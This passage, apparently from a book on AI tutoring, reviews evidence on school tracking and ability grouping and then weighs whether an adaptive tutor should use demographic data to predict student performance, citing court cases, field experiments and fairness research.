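The court found that the placement tests were unsuitable for most of the city's children because the testmakers had set their norms mainly on white middle-class children. High school students in the basic track took arithmetic instead of algebra, along with electives such as shop and typing. Most of their teachers had little or no training in special education, and about half were temporary. Classes usually had only 18 to 20 students, but the reduced curriculum left students unprepared for a higher track. The court called their chance of escape "remote".

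A congressional task force reported in 1966 that principals had put children in the basic track without the required psychological testing. When the schools tested 1,273 of these children, only 441 turned out to belong there. The court ordered the city to abolish the tracks, and the school board turned down Hansen's request to appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hobson v. Hansen*.

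Legal scholars have criticized the ruling for assuming that a fair test would measure innate ability, which few psychologists thought any test could do. But its findings about the curriculum don't depend on that mistake, because even with perfect placement, children in the basic track would have learned too little to leave it.

The California case concerned special classes for children whom schools labeled "educable mentally retarded". Black children made up 10 percent of the state's students but about 25 percent of these classes, and schools placed children in them partly on the basis of IQ scores. The classes taught social adjustment and economic usefulness. According to the appeals court's opinion, *Larry P. By Lucille P. v. Riles*, the curriculum was not meant to prepare students to return to regular instruction.

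The trial court found that the tests were culturally biased and that the state had not validated them for essentially permanent placements. It barred the state from using them to place Black children in these classes. According to the California Department of Education, the appeals court upheld part of the ruling and reversed part. In 1980 a federal judge in Chicago reviewed similar tests item by item, found only nine biased questions, and allowed schools to keep using the tests alongside other evidence.

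The two judges disagreed about bias, but even an unbiased test still has to be validated. As with personality traits, a test that predicts who will struggle in an ordinary class may not predict who would learn more in a special one.

*Keeping Track*, Jeannie Oakes's 1985 book, compares teaching in high and low tracks across about 300 English and math classes in 25 American secondary schools. Students in high tracks read literature, wrote essays and worked on mathematical ideas. Students in low tracks did basic computation, completed worksheets and practiced filling in forms. They also spent less class time on instruction and got less homework. Oakes did not assign students to tracks at random, so her book shows how the teaching differed but not how much of the later achievement gap those differences caused.

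### What experiments on grouping found

Grouping similar students together may both hurt and help weaker students. They lose stronger classmates, who might have helped them or raised the level of discussion, but the teacher can aim lessons at what the class can do. The economists Esther Duflo, Pascaline Dupas and Michael Kremer tested the net effect in 121 Kenyan primary schools and published the results in 2011.

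Each school got an extra first-grade teacher and split its first grade into two classes. About half of the schools split the children at random, and the rest put children with higher marks in one class and children with lower marks in the other. After 18 months, children in the schools that had split by marks scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average than children in the other schools. Both the stronger and the weaker half gained, and the advantage was still there a year after the experiment ended.

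The cutoff between the low and high classes fell near the middle of the group. A child just below it was among the best in the low class, while a child just above it was among the weakest in the high class and had much stronger classmates. The two did about equally well. Duflo and colleagues concluded that lessons closer to a child's level had made up for the loss of stronger classmates.

Unlike Washington's basic track, the low class in the Kenyan schools followed the same curriculum as the high class. The researchers also assigned teachers at random, so the low class didn't systematically get the weaker teacher. The result therefore shows that sorting by attainment can help weaker students when they get the same course and equally good teachers, but not that it helps when they get a reduced course or weaker teachers.

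In a 2016 paper, David Card and Laura Giuliano studied classes for high-achieving students in a large American school district. Any school with at least one fourth grader classified as gifted had to open a separate class for gifted and high-achieving students. Few schools had enough gifted students to fill the class, so schools gave the remaining seats to the other students with the highest scores on the previous year's tests. Card and Giuliano compared students who narrowly got a seat with those who narrowly missed one.

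The gains were concentrated among Black and Hispanic students, who scored about half a standard deviation higher in both reading and math and kept an advantage through sixth grade. Students who didn't get a seat neither gained nor lost. Students earned seats through their performance on schoolwork, under a fixed rule that left little room for a teacher's impression. But the study measures the benefit of entering a more demanding class, so a school can't use it to decide what to do with students at the bottom.

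Older research found less favorable results for grouping. According to Hodgen and colleagues, decades of studies show a small loss for low attainers and a small gain for high attainers. They add that most of these studies are American and more than 25 years old, and that none of the reviews pooling them is of high quality.

### The Student Grouping Study

Hodgen and colleagues compared setting directly with *mixed-attainment classes*, which deliberately include students of widely different attainment. They recruited 28 English secondary schools that already taught math in mixed classes and matched them with 69 similar schools that already used sets. They did not assign schools at random because, in their earlier trial of mixed classes, some schools had gone back to sets in the second year.

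The study followed pupils aged 11 to 13 for two school years, from September 2022 to July 2024. The researchers then compared scores on a standardized math test, adjusting for pupils' scores on the national test at the end of primary school. Eight schools had dropped out by then, and the analysis covered 14,877 pupils, 29.8 percent fewer than at the start. The loss was 25 percent in the mixed schools and 32 percent in the schools with sets.

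A negative number in this table means pupils in mixed classes did worse than similar pupils in schools with sets. Low, middle and high attainers are the bottom, middle and top thirds on the earlier test, and free school meals are a common measure of poverty.

| Pupils | Number | Effect of mixed classes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14,877 | −0.05 | −0.14 to 0.03 |
| Low attainers | 4,378 | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.13 |
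| Middle attainers | 5,360 | −0.04 | −0.13 to 0.05 |
| High attainers | 5,139 | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.03 |
| Eligible for free school meals | 2,883 | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.10 |

Only the loss for high attainers is statistically clear, and its size is uncertain. A second analysis compared the two groups of schools at each point in the range of final scores. It found a difference of only −0.05 near the top, with an interval that included zero. The result for low attainers is less certain than "no difference" suggests. Its interval reaches 0.13, so mixed classes could help low attainers about as much as they seem to harm high attainers.

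Low attainers' confidence in math was 0.19 standard deviations lower in the mixed schools than in the schools with sets, although the researchers had expected mixed classes to raise it. A head of math at one of the mixed schools suggested that this was because weaker students lose heart when they repeatedly see others succeed.

Classroom visits help explain the high attainers' results. In almost every lesson, in both kinds of school, the teacher explained something to the whole class and then set everyone the same problems. Becky Taylor, one of the study's leaders, recalled meaningful group work in only two of 47 lessons when interviewed for Tes' *Why mixed-ability teaching is down, but not out* (2026). Mixed classes moved at about the pace of a bottom set. Fast finishers got extra challenges, but these often had little to do with the lesson, and the class rarely discussed them. High attainers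 may therefore have lost out because they got the same lesson as everyone else, which a tutor that works with one student at a time can avoid.

### What critics say about the study

Newspapers widely reported the study as evidence against mixed classes, but Marks (2026) argues in *Does the Student Grouping Study really support a call to back setting?* that it can't support that conclusion. She notes that the overall result was not statistically significant, that the study lost pupils, and that 40 percent of the mixed schools had moved their lowest attainers into separate "nurture groups", so they were not fully mixed. She also thinks the study tested different ways of arranging classes but not different ways of teaching them, because teaching was so similar in both kinds of school.

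The matching was also imperfect. Yarker (2026), in *Stretch and challenge?*, points out that inspectors had rated 15 percent of the mixed schools as needing improvement, against 3 percent of the schools with sets, which could have made mixed classes look worse than they are. He also stresses that the mixed schools had more poor pupils and more who spoke another language at home. But these differences were smaller among the pupils in the analysis, and the two groups had almost identical average scores on the earlier test, at 77.0 and 77.2. The inspection ratings are therefore the more serious problem, since they may reflect the quality of teaching.

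Different summaries of the same results can also leave different impressions. The Research Schools Network's *The setting signal* contrasts a neutral summary of the study with the Education Endowment Foundation's press release headline, *High-attaining maths pupils make more progress when grouped by attainment*. Both are accurate, but a school leader who read only the headline might miss that low attainers did about equally well either way.

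Jeremy Hodgen, one of the study's researchers, told Tes that he hoped schools would not change their grouping overnight because of it. Francis (2026), who heads the charity that funded the study, notes in *Why a new EEF study should not stop debates on setting* that much of the international evidence concerns different courses or even different schools, rather than sets like those in England.

### Which features of tracking do the harm

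English sets also seem to have avoided some of the features that made Washington's basic track harmful. In a survey answered by 68 schools with sets, 43 rotated teachers between high and low classes from year to year. Only six tended to give their subject experts to the higher sets, while 13 tended to give them to the lower ones. Together with the Kenyan experiment, this suggests that the harm comes less from grouping itself than from the weaker content, weaker teaching, limited movement between groups and stigma that schools attach to it. No experiment has separated the effects of these four factors, but a tutor that sets the level separately for every skill can be checked for each of them.

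**Weaker content** is the hardest to avoid. A student in a low track misses whole topics, and a tutor that gives a student one overall level can cause the same loss. If a program records Sam as "fourth-grade math" because of his arithmetic, it may hold back geometry that he could learn now. Setting a level for each skill prevents this, since trouble with common denominators doesn't affect his work with angles. But the tutor could still keep him on earlier skills in every topic, so he might not reach the material his class is learning.

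**Weaker teaching** should be less of a problem, since the same software can teach every student. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Within class attainment grouping setting and streaming* notes a similar advantage of grouping within a class, where everyone has the same teacher. But the audits of language models suggest that a "low level" note about a student could change how the tutor teaches. A school could also give its weaker classes the software and its stronger classes the best teachers, which would recreate the problem outside the tutor.

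**Little movement** between sets is the problem with tracking that software can reduce most. Three right answers can be enough for a tutor to raise its estimate of one skill, while a student in the wrong set may wait until the end of the year to move. Some programs give up part of this advantage. i-Ready, which many American schools use, places students with a diagnostic test that schools usually give three times a year. A student who rushes through the test may start too low and have to repeat material they already know, unless a teacher changes the path. A student can also get stuck on easy problems, as Sam did.

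Moving students between sets may achieve little by itself. Tes' *Moving sets during school year 'rarely' leads to better attainment* (2026) reports that England's National Institute of Teaching found no link between changing sets during the year and better results. One possible reason is that students who move up have missed things their new class has already covered. An AI tutor can teach them those things first, and it can move a student up in one skill without changing anything else. An earlier attempt to improve setting, described in the Education Endowment Foundation's *Setting pupils by attainment unlikely to boost attainment*, also had little success. Schools in the trial were supposed to place pupils by attainment and allocate teachers more fairly, but Hodgen and colleagues found that many didn't follow the plan, partly because of timetables.

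**Stigma** is less straightforward than the other three. Kirby (2026), in *Rendered invisible*, recalls being near the bottom of a top math set and always worrying about being moved down. Yet low attainers in the Student Grouping Study were less confident in mixed classes, where nobody had put them in a bottom set. Students compare themselves with the people around them, whatever the school calls the groups. A tutor explains and corrects in private, which may spare weaker students some of this comparison. But a program that displays "Grade 4" on a sixth grader's screen, or ranks the class by lessons completed, makes the comparison public again.

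### Below-grade work in adaptive software

Adaptive software could reproduce tracking mainly by keeping students on work from earlier grades. Suppose Lena starts sixth grade ready for fourth-grade math. If a program teaches her everything she missed, in order, at one grade per year, she will finish sixth-grade math at the end of eighth grade. Every lesson will have been at the right level, but she will start high school still two years behind, without any seventh- or eighth-grade math.

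The tutor could instead teach sixth-grade math now and go back only for the skills each topic needs. Before Lena multiplies fractions, it can check whether she understands what a fraction of a number is and briefly teach it if she doesn't. Any other gaps from fourth and fifth grade can wait until a topic requires them.

The best evidence for giving students work below their grade level comes from India. In 2019, Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian published a randomized trial of Mindspark, software that sets work at each student's actual level. A lottery gave some of 619 students in Delhi, many of them several grades behind, free places at after-school centers that combined the software with small-group teaching. After about four and a half months, lottery winners scored 0.37 standard deviations higher in math and 0.23 higher in Hindi than those who did not win.

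Students at all levels gained by similar amounts. The weakest benefited most relative to what they would otherwise have learned, because similar students without a place had made almost no progress at school. For them, going back to easier material was better than grade-level teaching they couldn't follow. But the centers didn't clearly raise their math marks on school exams, which tested grade-level material. Students can learn a lot from below-grade work and still be unable to do the work of their own grade. The trial also can't separate the effect of the software's choice of level from the effects of the extra teaching time and the small groups.

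Teach to One, a U.S. middle school program, uses an algorithm to give each student a daily lesson that may come from an earlier grade. An evaluation in Elizabeth, New Jersey, published in 2019, found no clear effect on state test scores. Those tests mostly cover grade-level material, so they could miss progress on earlier skills. But a program that is supposed to help students catch up should eventually improve their grade-level results too.

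The most direct evidence for starting with grade-level work comes from a 2021 study by Zearn, a nonprofit with a widely used online math program, and TNTP, an education nonprofit. They compared elementary school classes that had begun at a similar level. Some first spent more time on material from earlier grades, while others started on their own grade's material and went back only when needed. The second group completed more grade-level lessons and struggled less. Zearn and TNTP call the second approach "acceleration", although it keeps students with their grade rather than moving them ahead of it.

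Zearn and TNTP also found that students of color and students from low-income families were more likely to get earlier material first, even when they had already succeeded with grade-level work. The court found the same pattern in Washington, but nobody had placed the students in this study in a separate track.

This comparison is weaker than the Indian trial, however, because teachers chose which approach to use. Those who kept classes on grade-level material may have been better teachers or known that their students could manage it. The researchers also measured progress through Zearn's own lessons, and one of the two organizations behind the study makes the program. The very large number of students doesn't correct for these problems.

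Ordinary classrooms provide better evidence that support can make grade-level work possible. In 2003, Chicago's public schools began giving a second daily period of algebra, instead of an easier course, to ninth graders who had scored below the national median in math. Kalena Cortes, Joshua Goodman and Takako Nomi compared students just above and just below the cutoff and found that the extra period raised test scores, high school graduation rates and college enrollment. The students studied the same subject as everyone else for twice as long, much as tutoring software can give a student more problems on the same skill.

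Whether students do better starting on earlier grades' material or their own grade's probably depends on how far behind they are. Mindspark's students were often years behind, and the weakest of them learned almost nothing from grade-level lessons. If a sixth grader lacks only equivalent fractions, though, the tutor can teach that skill while staying on the sixth-grade topic. Khan Academy's experiment with prerequisite skills took this approach and found a small gain, but nobody has yet run a long trial comparing the two starting points within the same tutor.

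## Using group membership to predict a student's performance

A tutor has to choose a first problem for every new student. The *cold start* is the period before it has enough answers to estimate a student's skill. During this period, a tutor could guess the student's skill from family income, first language or ethnicity, and there is a reasonable argument for doing so. Groups of students differ in average achievement, and the tutor knows nothing else about the student yet. A more accurate first estimate leads to better first lessons, so a tutor that uses group averages will teach new students better than one that ignores them.

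People can accept this argument without believing that group differences are innate. The averages may reflect unequal schools, and a low first estimate could get a student more help. The tutor could also drop the guess once it had enough of the student's answers. But each of the three premises is only partly true.

### How much the guess saves

Suppose half of the students from richer families can already add fractions when they start the unit, but only a fifth of those from poorer families can. Lena is from a richer family and Sam is from a poorer one, so the tutor starts with a 0.50 probability that Lena can add fractions and a 0.20 probability that Sam can. It updates these estimates using knowledge tracing, with the same slip, guess and learning values as before, and lets a student move on when their estimate reaches 0.95.

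| Answers | Lena's estimate | Sam's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Right, right | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Right, right, right | already moved on | 0.98 |
| Wrong | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Wrong, right, right | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Wrong, right, right, right | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Lena can move on after two right answers and Sam after three, so guessing from group membership saves Lena one question. If both miss the first question, the guess saves nothing, because each then needs three more right answers. The guess never saves Sam time, because he would also have needed three right answers if the tutor had started everyone at 0.35, the average of the two groups.

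One extra question is a small difference, but it can add up. If the tutor went back to the group guess for each of 100 skills, a student in Sam's group who already knew them all would have to answer 100 more questions than an equally skilled student in Lena's. By then the tutor would have hundreds of the student's answers and no reason to use family income. The guess matters more if it also determines the kind of work a student gets, since Sam could then get problems too easy to show that the guess was wrong.

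Real groups also overlap a lot. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by half a standard deviation on average, and the scores in each follow a bell curve. A random student from the lower group will outscore a random student from the higher group 36 percent of the time. Knowing which group a student belongs to reduces the typical error in predicting their score by only about 3 percent.

### What else a tutor can know

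A tutor usually knows more about a new student than their group membership. The school year, the course and the unit the teacher has assigned narrow down what the student is likely to know. A returning student who starts a new topic also has a record on other topics. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2026) revisits an earlier finding that neural networks outperformed other methods partly because they made better predictions when students began practicing a skill. A likely reason is that such a network can use a student's answers about multiplication in its first estimate for fractions. In the newer data, accuracy varied with the type of problem and the stage of practice.

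Prediction is harder for a student who has never used the software. *Cold Start Problem* (2025) trained three neural networks on past students and tested them only on new ones. All three predicted poorly at first and improved as the answers came in. *MAML-KT* (2026) tried to speed this up by training a model to adjust to a student after a few answers. For five sets of ten new students on an American math platform, it predicted 67 to 76 percent of their third to tenth answers correctly, compared with 62 to 72 percent for the next best method. The sets were small, but the improvement appeared in all five.

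A tutor can also learn from a student's working. If Sam gets 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3, his working may show that he added the numerators and added the denominators. *Tracing Mathematical Proficiency Through Problem-Solving Processes* (2025) reports that this kind of information generally improved predictions, even when the models had only a student's first five answers.

The simplest solution is to ask the student a question. In the example, one right answer raises Sam's estimate from 0.20 to 0.60, an increase larger than the gap between the two groups. One wrong answer lowers Lena's from 0.50 to 0.24.

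Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues, in *Investigating Demographic Features and their Connection to Performance, Predictions, and Fairness*, measured how much a student's background adds to a record of their work. They used four public sets of student records. Background included gender, nationality, neighborhood and parents' education, depending on the dataset. Schoolwork included earlier scores and activity such as absences or visits to online materials. These are the results for their simpler, linear models:

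| Students | Measure | No information | Background only | Schoolwork only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian engineering students | Typical error in exam points | 23.1 | 20.5 | 14.5 | 14.4 |
| Portuguese secondary students | Typical error in grade points | 3.9 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| School students, mostly in Kuwait and Jordan | F1 score | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| British online university students | F1 score | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

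The F1 score measures how well a model sorts students into categories such as pass and fail. Lower errors and higher F1 scores mean better predictions. Predictions from background alone were clearly better than guessing in two of the four datasets. Adding background to a model that already used schoolwork barely improved its predictions.

Cohausz and colleagues also cite a study in which background mattered more early on, when the model had few past results. This supports the cold-start argument, but only for the brief period before a student has done any work.

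### The seven-college experiment

American community colleges have to place new students in courses before seeing how they do in college. Most give entering students a placement test and send those with low scores to remedial courses, which cost tuition but don't count toward a degree. Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez (2024), in *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, tested whether colleges could place students better by using more information about each one, without using group membership.

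For each college, the researchers built one algorithm for math and one for English. Each predicted a student's chance of getting at least a C in the college-level course, using placement test scores, high school grades and, where colleges had them, facts such as class rank, type of diploma and years since high school. Neither used race, gender or income. Faculty at each college then set the minimum chance a student needed to enter the college-level course.

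Faculty chose cutoffs that would keep pass rates the same, and these still let many more students into college-level courses. In an example the researchers prepared for colleges, the placement test puts 40 percent of students in college English, and 60 percent of those pass. An algorithm that admits everyone with at least a 45 percent chance of passing would put 75 percent of students in the course, with the same pass rate. This is possible because the test was keeping out many students who would have passed. Across the colleges, test scores typically explained less than 1 percent of the variation in who passed English and about 10 percent in math. High school grades typically explained another 10 percent in each subject.

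From 2016 to 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 12,526 students at seven colleges in New York State to placement by the test or by the algorithm. Compared with the test, the algorithm put 15 percent of students in a higher math course and 8 percent in a lower one. In English, it put 49 percent higher and 6 percent lower. Students placed by the algorithm passed 63 percent of the college credits they attempted, and the others passed 64 percent. Students whom only the algorithm would have admitted had a pass rate at least 10 percentage points higher than those whom only the test would have admitted.

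Most gaps between groups narrowed. Black students' placement in college English rose more than white students', and women's placement in college math rose more than men's. Hispanic students also gained in math, but by less than white students.

At one college, the researchers could also compare Black and white students who were equally likely to pass. Under the test, the Black students were 15 percentage points less likely than the white students to get into college math and 21 points less likely to get into college English. Under the algorithm, the gaps were about 6 points in math and less than 1 point in English.

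The experiment is good evidence that a student's own record can replace a poor measure and treat groups more equally. But the researchers never tested a version of the algorithm that used group membership, so the experiment can't show that group membership would have added nothing.

Bergman and colleagues' study casts doubt on the premise that better predictions lead to better lessons. The algorithm predicted who would pass, not who would benefit from a remedial course. From the students the two systems placed differently, they estimated that only about 10 percent would earn more credits by starting in remedial math, and 6 percent in remedial English. Placing students by expected benefit would have put the rest in college courses. A tutor has the same problem if it uses a group average to predict that Sam will get fractions wrong, because the prediction doesn't show whether easier problems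 would help him.

### Selective labels

To build an algorithm like this, researchers need records of earlier students who took the college-level course. But the colleges had admitted only students with high enough test scores to that course. The students they sent to remedial classes had no grade in it, so researchers couldn't tell from the records whether those students would have passed. Sam's tutor had the same selective labels problem when it gave him only easy problems.

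Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't show how rejected students would have done. Suppose a college admits 40 of every 100 students to English. Records for 1,000 students instead of 100 would give it 400 results instead of 40, but still no results for the students it turned away. It can only assume that what predicts success among the admitted students also predicts it among the rest.

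The researchers could check this assumption because the algorithm in the experiment admitted many students whom the test would have rejected. At the college where they checked it, 99 percent of students would have qualified for college English under at least one of the two systems, and 93 percent for college math. The researchers compared a model fitted only to students whom the test would have admitted with one fitted without this restriction.

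| | Math | English |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error, model fitted to students the test admitted | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Average squared error, unrestricted model | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Correlation between the two models' predictions | 0.94 | 0.22 |

The missing students made almost no difference to the error in math but nearly doubled it in English. The restricted English model did worse than giving every student a 50 percent chance of passing, which would have produced an error of 0.25. One reason is that high school grades and test scores had a different relationship with success among the students whom the test had turned away.

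A tutor that learns from group averages may also mistake a lack of opportunity for a lack of skill. If schools have rarely given poor students hard fraction problems, the records contain few successes by poor students on such problems, and nobody knows how the students who never got them would have done.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It used more than 40 facts, including race, gender, family income, test scores, attendance and the student's school. Schools received a list of names marked green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk.

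*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions with outcomes for about 215,000 students. The system ranked the students fairly well. Almost 97 percent of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 percent at moderate risk and under 70 percent at high risk.

The researchers then tested whether a high-risk label helped students get through school. The system assigned the label using a cutoff, so students just on either side of it were nearly identical except for the label. Those with the high-risk label were 5 percentage points more likely to graduate on time, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the label may have helped a lot or not at all.

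One explanation is that schools didn't know what to do with the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on them and did not systematically record what schools did. The state stopped providing the scores in October 2023 and told districts to use local data, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*.

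Including race didn't make the ranking fair. Among students whose real chance of graduating was 80 percent, the system estimated about 35 percent for white students and about 60 percent for nonwhite students. A school that helped the students with the lowest scores first would have helped white students before nonwhite students who were equally at risk.

Perdomo and colleagues also built a model that used only facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local incomes. They compared the 11 percent of students it ranked as most at risk with the 11 percent chosen by a model that also used facts about individual students. In the first group, 68 percent graduated on time, compared with 61 percent in the second. They argue that helping either group would raise the state's graduation rate equally, since few students in either were sure to graduate without help. This assumes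 that help works equally well for both groups, which they couldn't test directly.

The school-level model also predicts from group membership, since it gives every student in a district the same score. But a tutor that guessed Sam was poor could only change his lessons, while a state can respond to the school-level model by hiring counselors or reducing class sizes in the schools that need them most. Five high schools accounted for 10 percent of Wisconsin's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach was a "much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

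School-level predictions have a drawback too, because they overlook students who struggle in good schools. The researchers also warn that their results depend on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are, so the results may not hold in places like New York City.

### The case against demographic predictors

Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, argue that models should not use demographic data to predict student performance, but that researchers should use it to check the models. Their argument does not depend on such predictions being inaccurate. Some studies found that demographic data improved predictions, while others found no benefit or worse results.

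Their main practical objection is that a teacher can't act on race or family income. A teacher can respond to a warning that a student is often absent, and the warning goes away if the student starts coming to school. If the warning is partly based on the student's race, that part stays however much the student improves. Demographic data can also lead a model to rely less on more useful information. If homeless students miss more school, a model given data on homelessness may give less weight to absences, although a school can do more about absences than about housing.

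An accurate prediction can also reproduce someone else's bias. One team found that adding a demographic variable helped predict course grades, and when questioned about their paper, they said the variable was race. Among students with the same assignment grades and participation, those from a historically disadvantaged group got lower final grades. Baker and colleagues see this as a clear case of a model learning the instructors' bias. Telling those instructors that these students were at risk could make the bias seem justified.

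Group categories also hide large differences. In Seattle, nearly 40 percent of students in the category "Black / African-American" speak a language other than English at home. A model that relies on such categories will tend to make worse predictions for their less typical members. It can also miss a wealthy white student who is failing classes, because the student's background makes the risk seem low.

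Baker and colleagues are less worried when the stakes are low and the student decides. They suggest that a math program might use demographic data to rank stories for word problems, since a student who picks a dull one loses little. Even then, the tutor can exaggerate a slight average preference. If it lists football problems first for boys, boys will choose them more often because they come first, and the tutor will record this as a stronger preference.

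### What leaving group data out doesn't fix

Defenders of demographic predictors point out that a model can produce unequal results without them. Some other inputs act as stand-ins for group membership. In the United States, for example, a zip code can reveal a lot about a family's race and income. Other inputs reflect real inequalities in schooling. Removing race from a model leaves both kinds of input in place.

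Cohausz and colleagues compared how often a model predicted a good result for different groups among the students in Kuwait and Jordan. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates, and a common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.8 as a sign of bias. The linear model's ratio was 0.33 when it used background and schoolwork and 0.54 when it used schoolwork alone, so leaving out background narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

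Models also used the background facts, even though the facts were unnecessary. When the researchers deleted them without refitting the rest of the linear model, its prediction changed for 33 percent of the British students. So a developer can't assume that a model won't use group data just because the data is unnecessary.

A group label can sometimes correct an unfair measure. Suppose a tutor uses a practice test of word problems, which also measure reading, to predict results on a fractions exam with no words. A model that knows which students are learning English can learn that a 60 from one of them predicts the same exam result as a 70 from a native speaker. Without the label, it will underestimate the English learners. Cohausz and colleagues describe this pattern in general terms and note that the label becomes unnecessary if the model has a direct measure of the skill, such as scores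 on problems without words.

Another argument is that leaving out race is a form of color-blindness that hides the effects of racism. A system that lists only absences and suspensions can make a student seem solely responsible for problems that the school partly caused. Baker and colleagues accept that this can happen but reply that including race can also mislead. A principal who sees race listed as a risk factor may blame the student's culture and overlook what the school is doing.

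Some methods for making models fairer need group data during training. A developer can penalize the model more for errors about a group it often gets wrong, then withhold the group label when the model makes predictions for new students. The developer still has to choose what counts as fair, because it is mathematically impossible to satisfy every standard definition at once. If the tutor in the first example judged every student perfectly, it would let 50 percent of the richer group and 20 percent of the poorer group skip the fractions unit. It would therefore fail a test that required both groups to skip the unit at equal rates.

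Checking for bias requires group data too. Inside Higher Ed reports on a study of models that predicted which of about 15,000 American students would earn a bachelor's degree. The models wrongly predicted failure 19 percent of the time for Black students and 21 percent for Hispanic students, compared with 12 percent for white students and 6 percent for Asian students. Four methods of correcting the models reduced these disparities but didn't eliminate them. Finding the disparities and measuring the improvement required knowing the students' race, but an auditor can hold this information without giving it to the tutor.

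### The claim to be judged as an individual

Many people would object to group predictions even if they were accurate and harmless. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black high school students in Wisconsin write that it "felt wrong" for their skin color to affect whether the state labeled them high risk. They object partly because the system was often wrong, but also because it judged them by something other than what they had done. In the fractions example, Lena and Sam both answer two questions correctly, but only Lena can move on. Sam has to answer another because of how other students from poor families did.

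The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that judgments that seem individual also rest on generalizations. For example, Wisconsin calculated its score separately for each student, but a score of 60 meant that 60 percent of similar students in earlier years had graduated on time. Knowledge tracing also generalizes, because its slip and guess values come from other students. An estimate of 0.97 for Lena means that about 97 percent of students with her record should have the skill.

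The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed in 2011 that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information one can reasonably get. On this view, using group statistics is acceptable, and ignoring them could even be a failure to treat someone as an individual. But a tutor can nearly always ask Sam a question, so one that relied on his family income instead would still be treating him wrongly.

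Benjamin Eidelson, another philosopher of discrimination, connects the claim to people's capacity to shape their own lives. On his view, treating people as individuals means giving proper weight to evidence of their own choices. Sam's answers are at least partly his own doing, and he can improve them by practicing, but he can't change his family's income. A critic could reply that his answers also depend on luck, such as whether anyone at home talked to him about fractions. That luck would matter if the tutor were deciding what Sam deserved, but the tutor is only deciding what to teach him next.

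Another objection is that equal treatment might hurt the students it is supposed to protect. If the tutor started Sam's group at 0.50, about 2 in every 100 of those students would guess the first two answers correctly and move on without the skill. Starting them at 0.20 would reduce this to less than 1 in 100, so a low group estimate can protect them. But the tutor could protect them just as well without knowing anyone's income by starting every student at 0.20, and Lena would have to answer only one more question.

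## Proposed rules for what a tutor may infer and use

If the tutor starts every new student at the same estimate, it doesn't guess about Sam's family, but Lena has to answer one extra question. Under other proposed rules, the tutor also gives up some information or uses some of the student's time so that it guesses less.

### Keeping identity out of the instructions

The simplest rule is to leave a student's identity out of the text sent to the language model. A small program reads the school's records and passes on only what the lesson needs, such as the current problem, the student's recent answers on the same skill and any settings the student has chosen. For Lena, the program would pass on that she missed four of five questions on equivalent fractions, but not that she gets free school meals.

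The filter takes little effort to add, but how much it helps depends on the model. Removing stated descriptions would have eliminated most of the effect in the essay audit by Tan and colleagues, but with GPT-5-mini in *EduFair-Bench*, names had as large an effect as stated descriptions. A developer can also withhold names by sending the model a placeholder and having the app insert the real name into the reply.

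Dialect is harder to remove because it is part of what the student writes. Another model could rewrite each message in standard English first, but it might also change the mathematics. If Sam writes "I timesed the bottoms" and the rewritten version is "I found a common denominator", the tutor will credit him with an idea he may not have.

Separating the tutor's jobs works better. An ordinary program can mark an answer of 5/6 as right and choose the next problem from the marks alone, while the language model only writes the explanations. Sam's spelling might still affect the tone of an explanation, but it would not affect the difficulty of his next problem.

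### Asking instead of guessing

A tutor can find out what a student can do by setting a problem, and it can ask what help they want. It should ask about the help rather than the student, for example "Would you like this read aloud?" instead of "Are you dyslexic?" A diagnosis would be no more useful to the tutor than the answer to the first question. If the tutor offers everyone the same options, nobody has to disclose anything to get them.

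The UK Department for Education gives another reason to keep questions narrow. Its product safety standards for schools in England, *Generative AI* (updated January 2026), call for a tutor's prompts to stay on the learning task and not draw out personal or emotional disclosures. A tutor that follows them could ask "Is this too easy or too hard?" but not "Why don't you care about math?"

Asking students takes time, and they don't always know what helps them. Research on learning styles found that people's preferences are a poor guide to how they learn best. A tutor should therefore rely on students' answers for questions of access and comfort, such as font size or language, and on their work to decide how much support to give them with fractions. Some students also won't ask for help they need, because they're embarrassed or don't know it exists, and a tutor that guessed would sometimes have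 helped them.

### Estimates that expire

A tutor that checks old estimates with review questions has to decide when to ask them. Burr Settles and Brendan Meeder, working on the language app Duolingo, published a formula in 2016 that a developer could use to set an expiry date. They modeled the chance that a learner still remembers a word as

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *t* is the time since the learner last practiced and *h* is the half-life, the time it takes for the chance to fall to one half. Suppose Lena's half-life for adding fractions is 60 days. Her chance of getting a problem right is 80 percent after 19 days and 35 percent after 90, about the length of a summer break. If the tutor lets estimates expire at 80 percent, it asks her a review question after 19 days. If each right answer doubles her half-life, the next two reviews come 39 and then 77 days later.

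That is three questions in four and a half months for one skill, or 300 questions for 100 skills, though one problem can often review several skills. The numbers for fractions are invented, and Settles and Meeder studied vocabulary. A student who understands why fractions need a common denominator may retain the skill much longer than a memorized word.

Other entries in a tutor's record need different expiry rules:

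| Entry | What can change it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| "Weak on equivalent fractions" | The student's next answers on that skill | After a few weeks without practice |
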